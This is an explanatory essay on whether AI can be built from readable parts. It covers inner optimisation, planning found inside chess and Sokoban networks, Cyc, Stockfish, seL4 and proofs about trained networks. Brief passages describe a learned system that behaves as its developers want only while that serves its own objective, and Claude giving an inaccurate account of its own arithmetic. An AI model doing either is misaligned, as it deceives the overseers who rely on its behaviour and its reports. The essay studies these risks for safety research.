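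More informative training data would help, but agents with different goals can behave the same way even when the data seem to show which goal is rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a lamp that only a button can turn on, ten seconds after it is pressed. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light, not the button. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press it as often as they can.

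Training might favour a network that searches because the network has to cope with varied situations. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model in which they measure searching in bits, with one bit for each time a search halves the remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different strategy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

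(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a network that can do 20 bits of searching takes 400 bits. With ten situations, training without inner search gives each situation 1,000/10 = 100 bits, while building the searcher gives each 600/10 + 20 = 80. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 26, so building the searcher gives more. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions. If the model is roughly right, inner optimisation is most likely in general AI, which has to deal with more kinds of situation than any other system.

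A preference for short programs has a similar effect. Writing down the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits. A general method for finding routes might be shorter, and then a learning procedure that favours short programs would select the method even if it trained on only one maze. Builders who insist on compact, elegant learned content could therefore make inner optimisation more likely.

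An inner objective can also be harmless only until the system's world model improves. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a cleaning robot's objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and its world model wrongly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed, so it cleans well and scores well. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, its objective no longer gives it a reason to keep cleaning. A system that understood its training well enough might also behave as its developers wanted only while that served its own objective.

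A partial remedy, close to the separated design, is for developers to write the search themselves and train the network only to predict. This leaves less need for training to produce a second search. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this offers no guarantee in unfamiliar situations. They also point out that a system may need to reason about optimisation to predict people, because people often plan towards goals. The parts of the system that do this reasoning could then do some optimising of their own. A world model that predicts people well may therefore be less passive than the separated design assumes.

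### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019 nobody had a clear example of inner optimisation in a trained network. Some of the first good evidence that networks learn to consider future actions came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a trained network with a hand-written search algorithm. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million weights and chooses a move in a single pass, but still reached a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

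The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 on that move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activity for one square with the activity from the altered position. When they did this at one layer for the square of the third move, which is h4 in this puzzle, the average effect was enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of 61 other squares in each puzzle was, on average, enough to reduce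 it from 50% to only about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. They also trained a simple probe to predict the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

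To find positions where look-ahead was likely, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They followed only one line of play, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it does consider several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 follow-up, concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. When that happens, someone who took the look-ahead for the whole decision procedure would predict the wrong move.

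### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have gone further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in program for predicting the consequences of its moves.

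The researchers trained probes to read from the network's activations whether it would push a box off each square, and in which direction. When they drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. They also made the network stand still for five moves before playing, and the arrows became more accurate as it kept computing.

To test whether the arrows affected the network's behavior, they built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the final layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With patterns from random probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The network had therefore been using the plans, and people could change them.

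Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans in a similar network without probes. The network's memory has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the board. Of these, 59 mostly record which way a box or the player will move from each square. When the researchers erased what these channels carried over from one step to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers could not find a meaning for 21 of the channels.

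They also worked out how the network plans. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets, then extends these marks into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last few steps so that another route can emerge. If two routes compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The researchers used this understanding to multiply the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board.

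Taufeeque and colleagues say that this settles whether inner optimisers that act towards goals exist. The network certainly constructs and compares plans, and its objective differs slightly from the training objective. Training rewarded short routes by deducting 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels contain no such deduction. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

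This difference is harmless, but it matters to anyone who hopes to find a network's objective in one place. The goal of pushing boxes onto targets is fairly easy to see in the network, because the backward paths begin at the targets. The preference for short routes is part of how the search works, so an engineer who looked only for stored values would miss it. The weights that extend the paths also contain the network's knowledge of how boxes move. The network has a world model, an objective and a decision procedure to some extent, but they share parts. If Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a separately represented objective, this network meets it only loosely.

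### Proposals that depend on the separation

In 2022 Wentworth, who had argued that a diagram without its labels is as hard to read as a network, suggested that researchers "retarget the search". He hoped that advanced networks would contain a general search that works for many goals, with the current goal stored somewhere it can be changed. Interpretability researchers could then locate the stored goal and replace it with the network's own concept of what people want, without having to understand the rest of the network.

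The Sokoban results support part of this. Researchers found a search and steered it by editing activity they could interpret. But they changed its plans and its strength instead of giving it a new goal, and the preference for short routes shows that part of an objective can lie outside any replaceable target. A retargeted network would also have the same problem as in the flooded village, because if its concept of what people want is slightly wrong, a powerful search will find the cases where it is wrong. One supporter of retargeting would therefore aim for *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, because a system that lets people correct it could tolerate some errors in its other concepts, but fears that corrigibility would be harder to find in a network than human values.

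In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed an AI without a goal, called *Scientist AI*. It would develop theories to explain data and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It resembles AIXI without the rewards and the choice of actions. People could use it for research or as a guard on other AI systems. If another system proposed to open the floodgates, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a short written rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded, say, 1%. Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

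A short blocking rule would be easy to read and check, but the estimate would depend on a learned concept of harm. If that concept left out sedation, the guard would approve action B. A system trained only to answer questions might also still develop inner optimisation, for the reason Hubinger and colleagues give about predicting people. The proposal does remove one source of danger, since developers would not reward the system for getting things done in the world.

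In a third proposal, a research agenda published in September 2025, Thane Ruthenis aims to produce *standalone world models*, which would contain learned knowledge of the world in a form people could interpret, without an agent around it. A designer could then look up "person" or "safe", check what the concept covers, and write an objective that refers to it. This would address the flooded village more directly than the other two proposals. It is also the most demanding of the three, because it needs the readable world model that Byrnes and 1a3orn consider out of reach.

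### Does a language model have parts to separate?

Critics of the older research on agents say it assumed that an AI's decision procedure would be short, readable and separable from its world model, so that an engineer could connect it to a different world model. They say it also expected decision procedures to approach an ideal theory as AI became more powerful. None of this describes language models well. The weights that let a model predict what a doctor would write also help determine what it writes when a patient asks for advice. The model learns what a hypothesis or a cause is in the same way it learns everything else, and the same neurons represent these concepts and others. According to the critics, the decision procedure has only become more complicated as models have grown.

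The reply is that this results from how developers currently train models, and that they could train them differently. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of its game and then applies a hand-written search algorithm to it. An engineer can read the search algorithm even though the learned model is opaque. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best programs for chess, Go and shogi all combined hand-written search with learned judgement.

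These examples show that separation is possible, at least in games where the score supplies the objective, but not that it will last. Leela's engine has a hand-written search, yet Jenner and colleagues found that its network had also learned to look ahead. This is partly because its developers trained the network to imitate the results of an earlier version's search. A network trained only to predict events might be less likely to learn this.

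Separating planning from learned knowledge may also reduce performance. Bush and colleagues report that networks of the kind they studied, which mix knowledge and planning in the same weights, outperform MuZero at Sokoban. A developer who insisted on a readable, written decision procedure for that game would have had a weaker player.

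## Whether readable programs can match learned ones

Losing some skill at Sokoban to get a readable decision procedure matters little, but for general AI the loss in performance could decide whether anybody uses the readable design at all. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argues that a team willing to use any messy technique that works will finish before a team that needs a clean theory, so a safe design that arrives second may protect nobody. It argues that a 40% chance of achieving a design that is 40% likely to be safe (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%) is better than a 10% chance of achieving complete safety.

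Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the second 40% is an illusion. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, there will be about 1,000 corruptions on average, and the chance of none is practically zero. In his view, only exact methods that remove the risk from each rewrite would help. If he is right, the readable design has to be competitive as well as safe, because the looser design offers no protection if it wins.

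### Cyc, or common sense written by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. His earlier programs had produced some discoveries and then stopped producing new ones, and he concluded that a machine needs a vast stock of everyday knowledge before it can learn much on its own. He planned to have his staff type that knowledge in, which he compared to priming a pump. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, he expected it to learn by reading, and later by running its own experiments.

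Cyc needed the facts that writers leave out because every reader knows them. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat and Marcus (2023) write in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc's staff found such facts by reading ordinary text and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. For example, in a sentence about somebody leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" must refer to the horse. A staff member would record that horses have heads and barns don't, generalise the first fact to animals, and write it in formal logic.

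Suppose someone asks Cyc whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The relevant rules are that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant achievement, that people who see an event know who did what, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction, then concludes that the person is smiling. If asked why, it shows the whole chain of reasoning in stiff but readable English.

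A good general rule could replace millions of hand-typed facts. Cyc would have needed about 100 million separate facts to record that a moose is never a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Its staff instead connected it to biologists' classification of species and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

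But most of Cyc's rules are true only by default, so a long argument can be unreliable even when an auditor would find every step reasonable. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. If each step holds 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the conclusion holds only about 37% of the time. Cyc also searched for arguments against its conclusions, which would catch some of these errors.

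### What forty years of Cyc produced

Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, an "obituary" for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about $7 a rule. In 1990, Lenat expected to finish giving Cyc its initial knowledge by 1995. In 2001, he expected it to know as much as a typical person by 2007. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company was offering Cyc's knowledge to hospitals and banks, but Cyc had still not begun to learn by reading. Liu found no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent.

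One of Cyc's best-documented uses was at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could use it to find patients who had a certain infection after a certain operation. Lenat later claimed that 95% of the rules Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had already been in the system. If so, its general knowledge carried over to a new job, but the doctors still had to phrase their questions in restricted English and choose among Cyc's interpretations. Liu concludes that every known commercial use relied on standard expert-system and database methods, which other companies also sold. Former employees whom Liu quotes suspected that programmers had built much of each client's solution by hand, though Liu warns that nobody has verified this.

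Lenat and Marcus made the case for Cyc two years before Liu's essay. They argued that a trustworthy AI must be able to trace each conclusion back to its sources, which Cyc could do and language models could not, and they wanted to combine the two. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with techniques for organising knowledge that now touch most people's lives. These are good defences of Cyc's aim and by-products, but they don't show that it could do what learned systems do. In 2015 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had complained that outsiders could not tell what Cyc had accomplished, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation.

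Cyc also shows that a system with readable parts can still be hard to understand. Its staff sorted the rules into more than 20,000 contexts, some 50 levels deep, and a trained employee could take several minutes to find the right context for one new rule. A former programmer recalled spending whole days scrolling through versions of systems that did the same job, written up to 20 years apart, with no sign of which still worked.

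One example is Cyc's general theorem prover, the only component that could in principle attempt any question. It was so slow that Cyc's programmers added over 1,100 faster, specialised reasoners and kept the prover as a last resort. Eventually they noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and when they checked further back, they found that this had been happening for decades. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. The programmers had written every line of the prover and could explain exactly how it worked, but they had not known that it contributed nothing all that time.

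### An expert system that earned its keep

Expert systems with narrower aims did better. In the late 1970s John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began to write XCON (at first named R1) for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold its computers as separate parts. XCON checked that each order was complete and determined where every component and cable went, using if-then rules like "if the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller". XCON reportedly saved the company about $40 million a year.

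But the company kept releasing new products. Elliot Soloway and two colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and the company was developing a stricter language to rewrite it in.

A person can read any one of those rules in a few seconds, but one rule's action can satisfy another's condition, so a new rule may trigger or pre-empt an old one that its author has never seen. The 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. MIRI asked how readable 100,000 logical rules would be, and XCON provides a partial answer, since it was already in trouble with a sixteenth as many.

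Still, staff wrote the rules by hand in both projects, so the projects' record, like the one Cheng relies on, is weak evidence about rules a machine might find.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that over seventy years, general methods that make use of more computing had beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. In his view, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but then progress levels off. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

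The reason is the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys about 1,000 times as much computing after twenty years, while a team of experts writes rules no faster than before. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that can keep using the extra computing.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about where a system's knowledge comes from, though people often cite it against readable AI. Search is one of the two methods Sutton favors, and a search program can be short and clear. A learning procedure could also produce readable rules, and his argument would not count against that procedure if it improved with more computing.

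He did add that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that developers should build in only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity. Here he agrees with Byrnes and 1a3orn about learned content, but this is an opinion about the world that the history of chess programs doesn't establish.

### How much a readable chess program gave up

Chess allows a more exact comparison because players have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average,

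1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half. An advantage of 100 points means a score of about 64%, and 300 points means about 85%.

Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, looks ahead like Deep Blue and scores the positions it reaches. For years, people wrote the scoring formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that White gets 1.0 for an extra pawn, loses 0.5 because Black has both bishops, and loses 0.7 for an exposed king. The total is −0.2, slightly in Black's favour. A chess player can read this breakdown and object that the king is safer than it looks. Users could have Stockfish print a table of what each consideration contributed under the real formula.

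The formula was very good. Chess programs with formulas like it had long outplayed every human champion. According to the Stockfish project, version 11, which still used the formula, was 150 rating points stronger than the version that lost a match to DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program with a trained network.

In August 2020 the developers added a small network as another way to score positions. Its first layer had 256 units for each player's point of view, and its inputs recorded where each piece stood in relation to that player's king. An ordinary move takes a piece off one square and puts it on another, so the computer can subtract one set of 256 weights from the layer's running totals and add another. This takes 512 operations, compared with 7,680 to add up all 30 pieces again. The saving made the network fast enough for a program that scores millions of positions a second.

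According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the network soon made Stockfish about 100 points stronger. The developers kept the written formula for positions where one side was well ahead in material, because it was quicker, and this combination added up to 20 more points. In a 2025 forum discussion, *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, a user reported that version 16 played nearly 300 points better with its network than with the written formula. Another participant objected that the test was unfair to the formula, because the developers had by then adjusted the rest of the program to suit the network. Readable scoring therefore probably makes a chess program between 100 and 300 points weaker.

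Version 16.1, released in February 2024, removed the formula. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 27 points for 16.1, but that version also had a new main network and a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which did much the same job as the formula. The networks have continued to improve, and the 2026 release, Stockfish 19, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

Throughout this period, people still wrote the search. Its central method, *alpha-beta* pruning, saves work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A gives White a score of at least 0.3. It then looks at move B and finds that Black's first reply leads to −1.0. It can reject B without checking Black's other replies, because B is worth at most −1.0 to White. This reasoning is a proof, and it holds for any scoring method, including a network that nobody can read.

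The proof doesn't cover the whole search. Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to spend less time on moves that look unpromising. Volunteers test changes to those rules over thousands of games and keep the changes that win more. So anyone can read a number in the search, but the best explanation of its value may be that other values won fewer games. The old scoring formula contained many such numbers too.

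The first networks also learned from the formula, because their developers trained them on scores that the older, readable Stockfish had given to millions of positions after a search. The resulting opaque program surpassed the readable one.

How much the gap matters depends on the use. The readable version is good enough for someone who only wants to beat the human world champion, but a program that scores 15% against its rival would be eliminated from a tournament between programs. Developers of general AI have competed in something more like the tournament, so the gap matters more to them.

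### Where readable models keep up

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks readable models can often be as accurate as opaque ones. She limited this claim mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as a person's age. In a 2019 article, she urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

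Her best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is a trade secret, and it can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues used a learning procedure that searches for the best short list of rules, and it produced this one:

- predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20
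- otherwise, predict one if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- otherwise, predict one if the person has more than three prior offences
- otherwise, predict none.

Rudin reported that this was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a separate study of defendants in Florida, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. A more flexible statistical model with seven inputs did no better than COMPAS.

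Rich Caruana and colleagues got a similar result in 2015 with the pneumonia data that Lipton discussed. Their model adds up scores read from a curve for each fact about the patient and from a small chart for certain pairs of facts. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as higher risk about 86% of the time. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to read, did so about 85% of the time. Doctors could also see the misleading pattern for asthma on the curve in Caruana's model and correct it.

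Rudin explains such ties by arguing that when many different models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Many models are likely to be that close when the outcome depends largely on things the data don't record. In the Florida data, predicting that no defendant would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time, and even the best formula improved on that by only 12 percentage points. Age and past convictions accounted for most of what could be predicted, and using the other columns more cleverly couldn't make up for the missing information.

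Chess is different, because the board contains everything relevant and a better model can always extract more. Language is different too, and in both cases nobody has prepared the input variables. In Rudin's examples, people had already reduced a messy life to variables such as "age" and "prior offences" before any learning began. A camera image of a million pixels is about three million numbers, none of which means anything alone. Rudin's group has built image models that point to a resembling part of a known example ("this beak looks like that beak"), but a trained network still recognises the beak. Her results are a strong argument for readable models in courts and hospitals, but we can infer little from them about a system that must create its own variables.

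### Evolved programs that people can read

The circuit Thompson evolved baffled him, but evolved designs aren't always so hard to understand. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which applies variation and selection to ordinary computer code. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it, and language models propose the changes.

One result was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule is a few lines long, and Google said that it recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google had also tried a trained network for this task, but chose the evolved rule because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

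AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method before that, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, takes 49. Anyone with patience can check the new method by expanding its formulas, but the formulas don't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. People can therefore know that such a program is correct in every case without understanding why it works.

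AlphaEvolve's score, like Thompson's, rewards only performance. Its programs are readable because the language models that write them learned from code that people wrote for one another, whereas Thompson's method made random changes to a string of bits. This readability is encouraging but fragile, because selection favors a tangled version of the code if it scores slightly higher. The method also needs an automatic score. Engineers can measure wasted computing time, but nobody has a program that scores how well another program understands the world.

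AI could nevertheless reduce the labor needed for a project like Cyc. In 2025 Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal behind Cyc persists in the field. One of them, Michael Witbrock, had been a leading figure at Lenat's company. By Liu's account, Lenat's staff once needed about 80 minutes to write and test a rule, whereas a language model can draft one in seconds. But the staff also checked each rule by hand. If checking takes one minute per rule, checking 30 million rules would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years. That is an eighth of the labor that went into Cyc, and it would leave the interactions between rules unchecked.

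### Do people understand a program that an AI wrote for them?

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, reported that AI had ported 535,496 lines of Bun's code in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Sumner's report comes from an interested party, since Bun has belonged since December 2025 to Anthropic, which sells AI systems that write code. If the report is accurate, the engineer can't have read everything, because 11 days without sleep allow less than two seconds a line. At ten seconds a line, reading it all would take about 37 weeks at 40 hours a week.

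A port is a favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, and those who knew the old program can look for the same parts in the new one. A program that an AI writes from scratch has no older version to compare it with, and perhaps nobody has ever understood how it works.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described in 1985 why that could be a serious loss. He had watched one group of programmers write a compiler and a second group try to extend it. The second group was competent and motivated, had the full text of the program with notes and explanations of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. Yet several times they proposed additions that would have spoiled the program's structure and ignored what it could already do. The first group saw the problem at once and found simple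 solutions that fitted the structure. Naur concluded that the first group had a theory of their program, an understanding of why it was as it was, which they could not fully write down.

If Naur was right, people who receive a program from an AI are in the second group's position, and they may have no first group to consult. They can ask the AI for its reasons, but its account of its own code could be wrong, just as Claude explained its addition of 36 and 59 by a method it had not used. A proof that the program meets its specification would reduce the need for such an account, but only for the properties somebody thought to specify.

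Researchers could test how well people understand two programs that do the same job, one written by people and one by an AI, by giving engineers a week to study one of them. The engineers would predict what their program does with unusual inputs before running it, then look for a planted fault, then add a feature without help from any AI. The original human authors would do the same tasks, to show how much engineers miss after a week of reading. Some groups could also receive an AI's explanation of the code with one deliberate error. If they didn't notice the error, the explanation would have made them more confident without helping them understand the program.

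## What could be proved about a design that was fully understood

If engineers built a competitive AI from parts they understood, they would then want to prove that it was safe. Ordinary software gives the best indication of how much they could prove, because engineers have occasionally designed a whole program so that they could prove it correct.

### seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof

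A *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It shares the computer's memory and processor among the other programs. Because it fully controls the hardware, a mistake anywhere in it can do any kind of damage. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a kernel of that name and its machine-checked proof. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly.

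The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's lines of C and was 200,000 lines long when the team completed it in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that a printout would make a stack of paper half a metre high. Designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and libraries, so the team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take only eight person-years, including the proof.

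The main theorem is that the C code does nothing its specification doesn't allow. The specification leaves some choices open. For example, it lets the kernel give the processor to any program ready to run, while the C code follows a particular order of priority. To prove that the code conforms, the team defined when a state of the real kernel matches a state in the specification. They then showed that if the two match before a step of the code, the specification allows a step after which they match again. So if they match at the start, every later state of the kernel matches one the specification allows. The argument about the margin in the braking rule had the same form.

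It follows that the kernel never crashes, never writes past the end of the space it has set aside, and always finishes what a program asks it to do. This is true whatever programs run on it, including malicious ones, because the team modelled those programs as making arbitrary changes to any memory they control.

The last stage of the proof revealed 160 mistakes in the C code, only 16 of which had been caught by testing, early use and automatic analysis. According to the seL4 project, nobody has since found the verified code departing from its specification. The developers are reporting on their own work, but they also acknowledge small defects in every kind of code the proof doesn't cover, which suggests that the proof explains the verified code's better record.

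The team later extended the proof to cover the machine code and security, as they describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They have now proved that, on some processors, one program can't alter another's data without permission. The current proofs total 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*.

The proofs depend on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. These include that the hardware works as the model predicts, that the assembly code is correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state. The proofs also assume that devices that can write to memory by themselves don't overwrite the kernel. The proof of secrecy ignores timing, so a program might still work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

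### Design choices that made the proof possible

The team kept the kernel small by moving as much as they could out of it. Ordinary programs control the devices and decide how to divide up memory, and the kernel only enforces their decisions. The team therefore had to prove that the enforcement works, but not that the decisions are sensible.

They also prevented events from overlapping. If two tasks of ten steps each can interrupt each other at any point, the 20 steps can occur in 184,756 different orders, and a proof has to cover all of them. The kernel ignores interruptions while it is working, except at a few places its designers chose, and the verified version runs on a single processor.

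The programmers gave up some features of C, such as jumping to an arbitrary line. Before writing any C, they built a prototype in Haskell, a language in which a function's effects on the rest of the program are explicit. The proof team worked on this prototype and asked for about 500 changes to it and to the specification. About half corrected mistakes, and the rest made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues report that seL4 still performs about as well as other fast kernels of its type.

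Later changes can take a lot of work to verify, though. Much of the proof concerns *invariants*, facts that must always be true, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. A change to one function can break an invariant that the whole kernel relies on. One new feature added less than 5% to the code, but it violated key invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Another addition took a day to write and less than a week to verify because it hardly interacted with anything else.

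Verifying a 400-million-line codebase like Microsoft's would take nearly 600,000 person-years at the rate of the original seL4 proof, excluding the work on tools. AI systems can now write most of a proof, as they did for Signal, so this is no longer a realistic estimate of the labour. But they can't remove the interactions that make a change laborious. A general AI's parts would have to be separated as carefully as seL4's, on a much larger scale.

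### Rice's theorem, and the code one writes or finds

People sometimes object that mathematics rules out proofs of safety. They usually have in mind Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which states that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Rice's theorem builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no checker can always determine whether a program will ever stop, a question known as the *halting problem*. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when run on its own text. D would run forever if the checker predicts that the program stops, and would stop otherwise. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if the checker predicts that it won't, and runs forever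 if the checker predicts that it will. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

The same is true of a safety checker. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a village's floodgates, it could solve the halting problem. For any program P that has nothing to do with floodgates, we could write a new program that runs P and then opens the gates. The new program opens the gates if and only if P stops, so checking it would show whether P stops.

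These theorems concern a checker that must give the right answer for *every* program. Engineers need a proof about only one program, and they can choose which one to write. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any program that gets that result. This is how the seL4 team could prove that every request to the kernel finishes, although no method can determine for all programs whether they finish.

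The program that repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1 shows why it matters who wrote the code. Starting from 27, it climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The *Collatz conjecture* is the unproved claim that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Mathematicians have proved that for large enough x, at least x^0.84 of the numbers up to x do. If 10¹⁰⁰ is large enough, the proof guarantees this for only one in 10¹⁶ of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰.

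An engineer may therefore be unable to prove that somebody else's program always stops if it contains this loop. If the starting numbers fit into 64 bits, however, the check of all numbers up to 2⁷¹ is enough, provided the program has room for the larger numbers the loop produces. Whoever writes the program can make sure that it stops by limiting the loop to a million steps, though the program will then sometimes have to report that it reached the limit without finishing.

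A trained network is like a program that somebody found rather than wrote, because nobody chose its contents to make a proof easy. Networks are hard to verify because they have an enormous number of possible inputs, so researchers need a way to avoid checking each one. The halting problem and Rice's theorem are not the obstacle, because a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it writes and so always finishes.

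### Proofs about trained networks

Understanding a network might provide a compact proof of its performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

The researchers first worked out how the networks did the task. Each network has a single attention layer, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 63, 62, 62 and 62, the 63 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention. When the gap is wider, the largest number gets nearly all of the attention.

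They then wrote 102 kinds of proof, each of which guarantees that a network is right on at least some percentage of inputs. One kind requires no understanding of the network. It runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy. Another kind splits the network into its separate paths and shows that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on others. This took only about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy. The proofs that used everything the researchers knew about the attention layer took around 2 million operations, and even the better ones guaranteed only about 60% to 70% accuracy.

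Proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter but gave weaker guarantees, because the researchers' description of the network was slightly inexact and a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the description leaves out. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the description more closely.

Assuming the worst becomes much more costly in a deep network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how errors can grow. If the description of one layer is wrong by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify a difference by at most K, the error after that layer is at most

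K·ε + e,

where e is the new error from describing the second layer. Suppose K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.1. After ten layers the limit is nearly 3,000, and the proof guarantees nothing. In the real network, the errors might mostly cancel out, but the proof can't rely on this unless somebody knows why they do.

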